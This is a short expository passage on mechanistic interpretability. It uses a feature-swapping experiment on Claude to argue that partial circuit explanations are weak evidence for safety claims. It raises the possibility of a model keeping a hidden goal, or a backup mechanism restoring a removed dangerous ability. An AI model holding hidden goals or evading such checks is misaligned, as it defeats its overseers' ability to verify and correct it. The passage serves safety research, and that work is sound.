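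Partial explanations have been enough for some purposes. Researchers who replaced Claude's "Texas" features with "California" features could predict that it would answer "Sacramento", although their graph left out most of what the model was doing. They did not need to know whether another group of features would have worked as well. But when researchers try to remove a dangerous ability from a model, a backup mechanism that their tests missed could restore it. Finding one working circuit is also weak evidence that a model has no hidden goal, because researchers have to rule out the other circuits.
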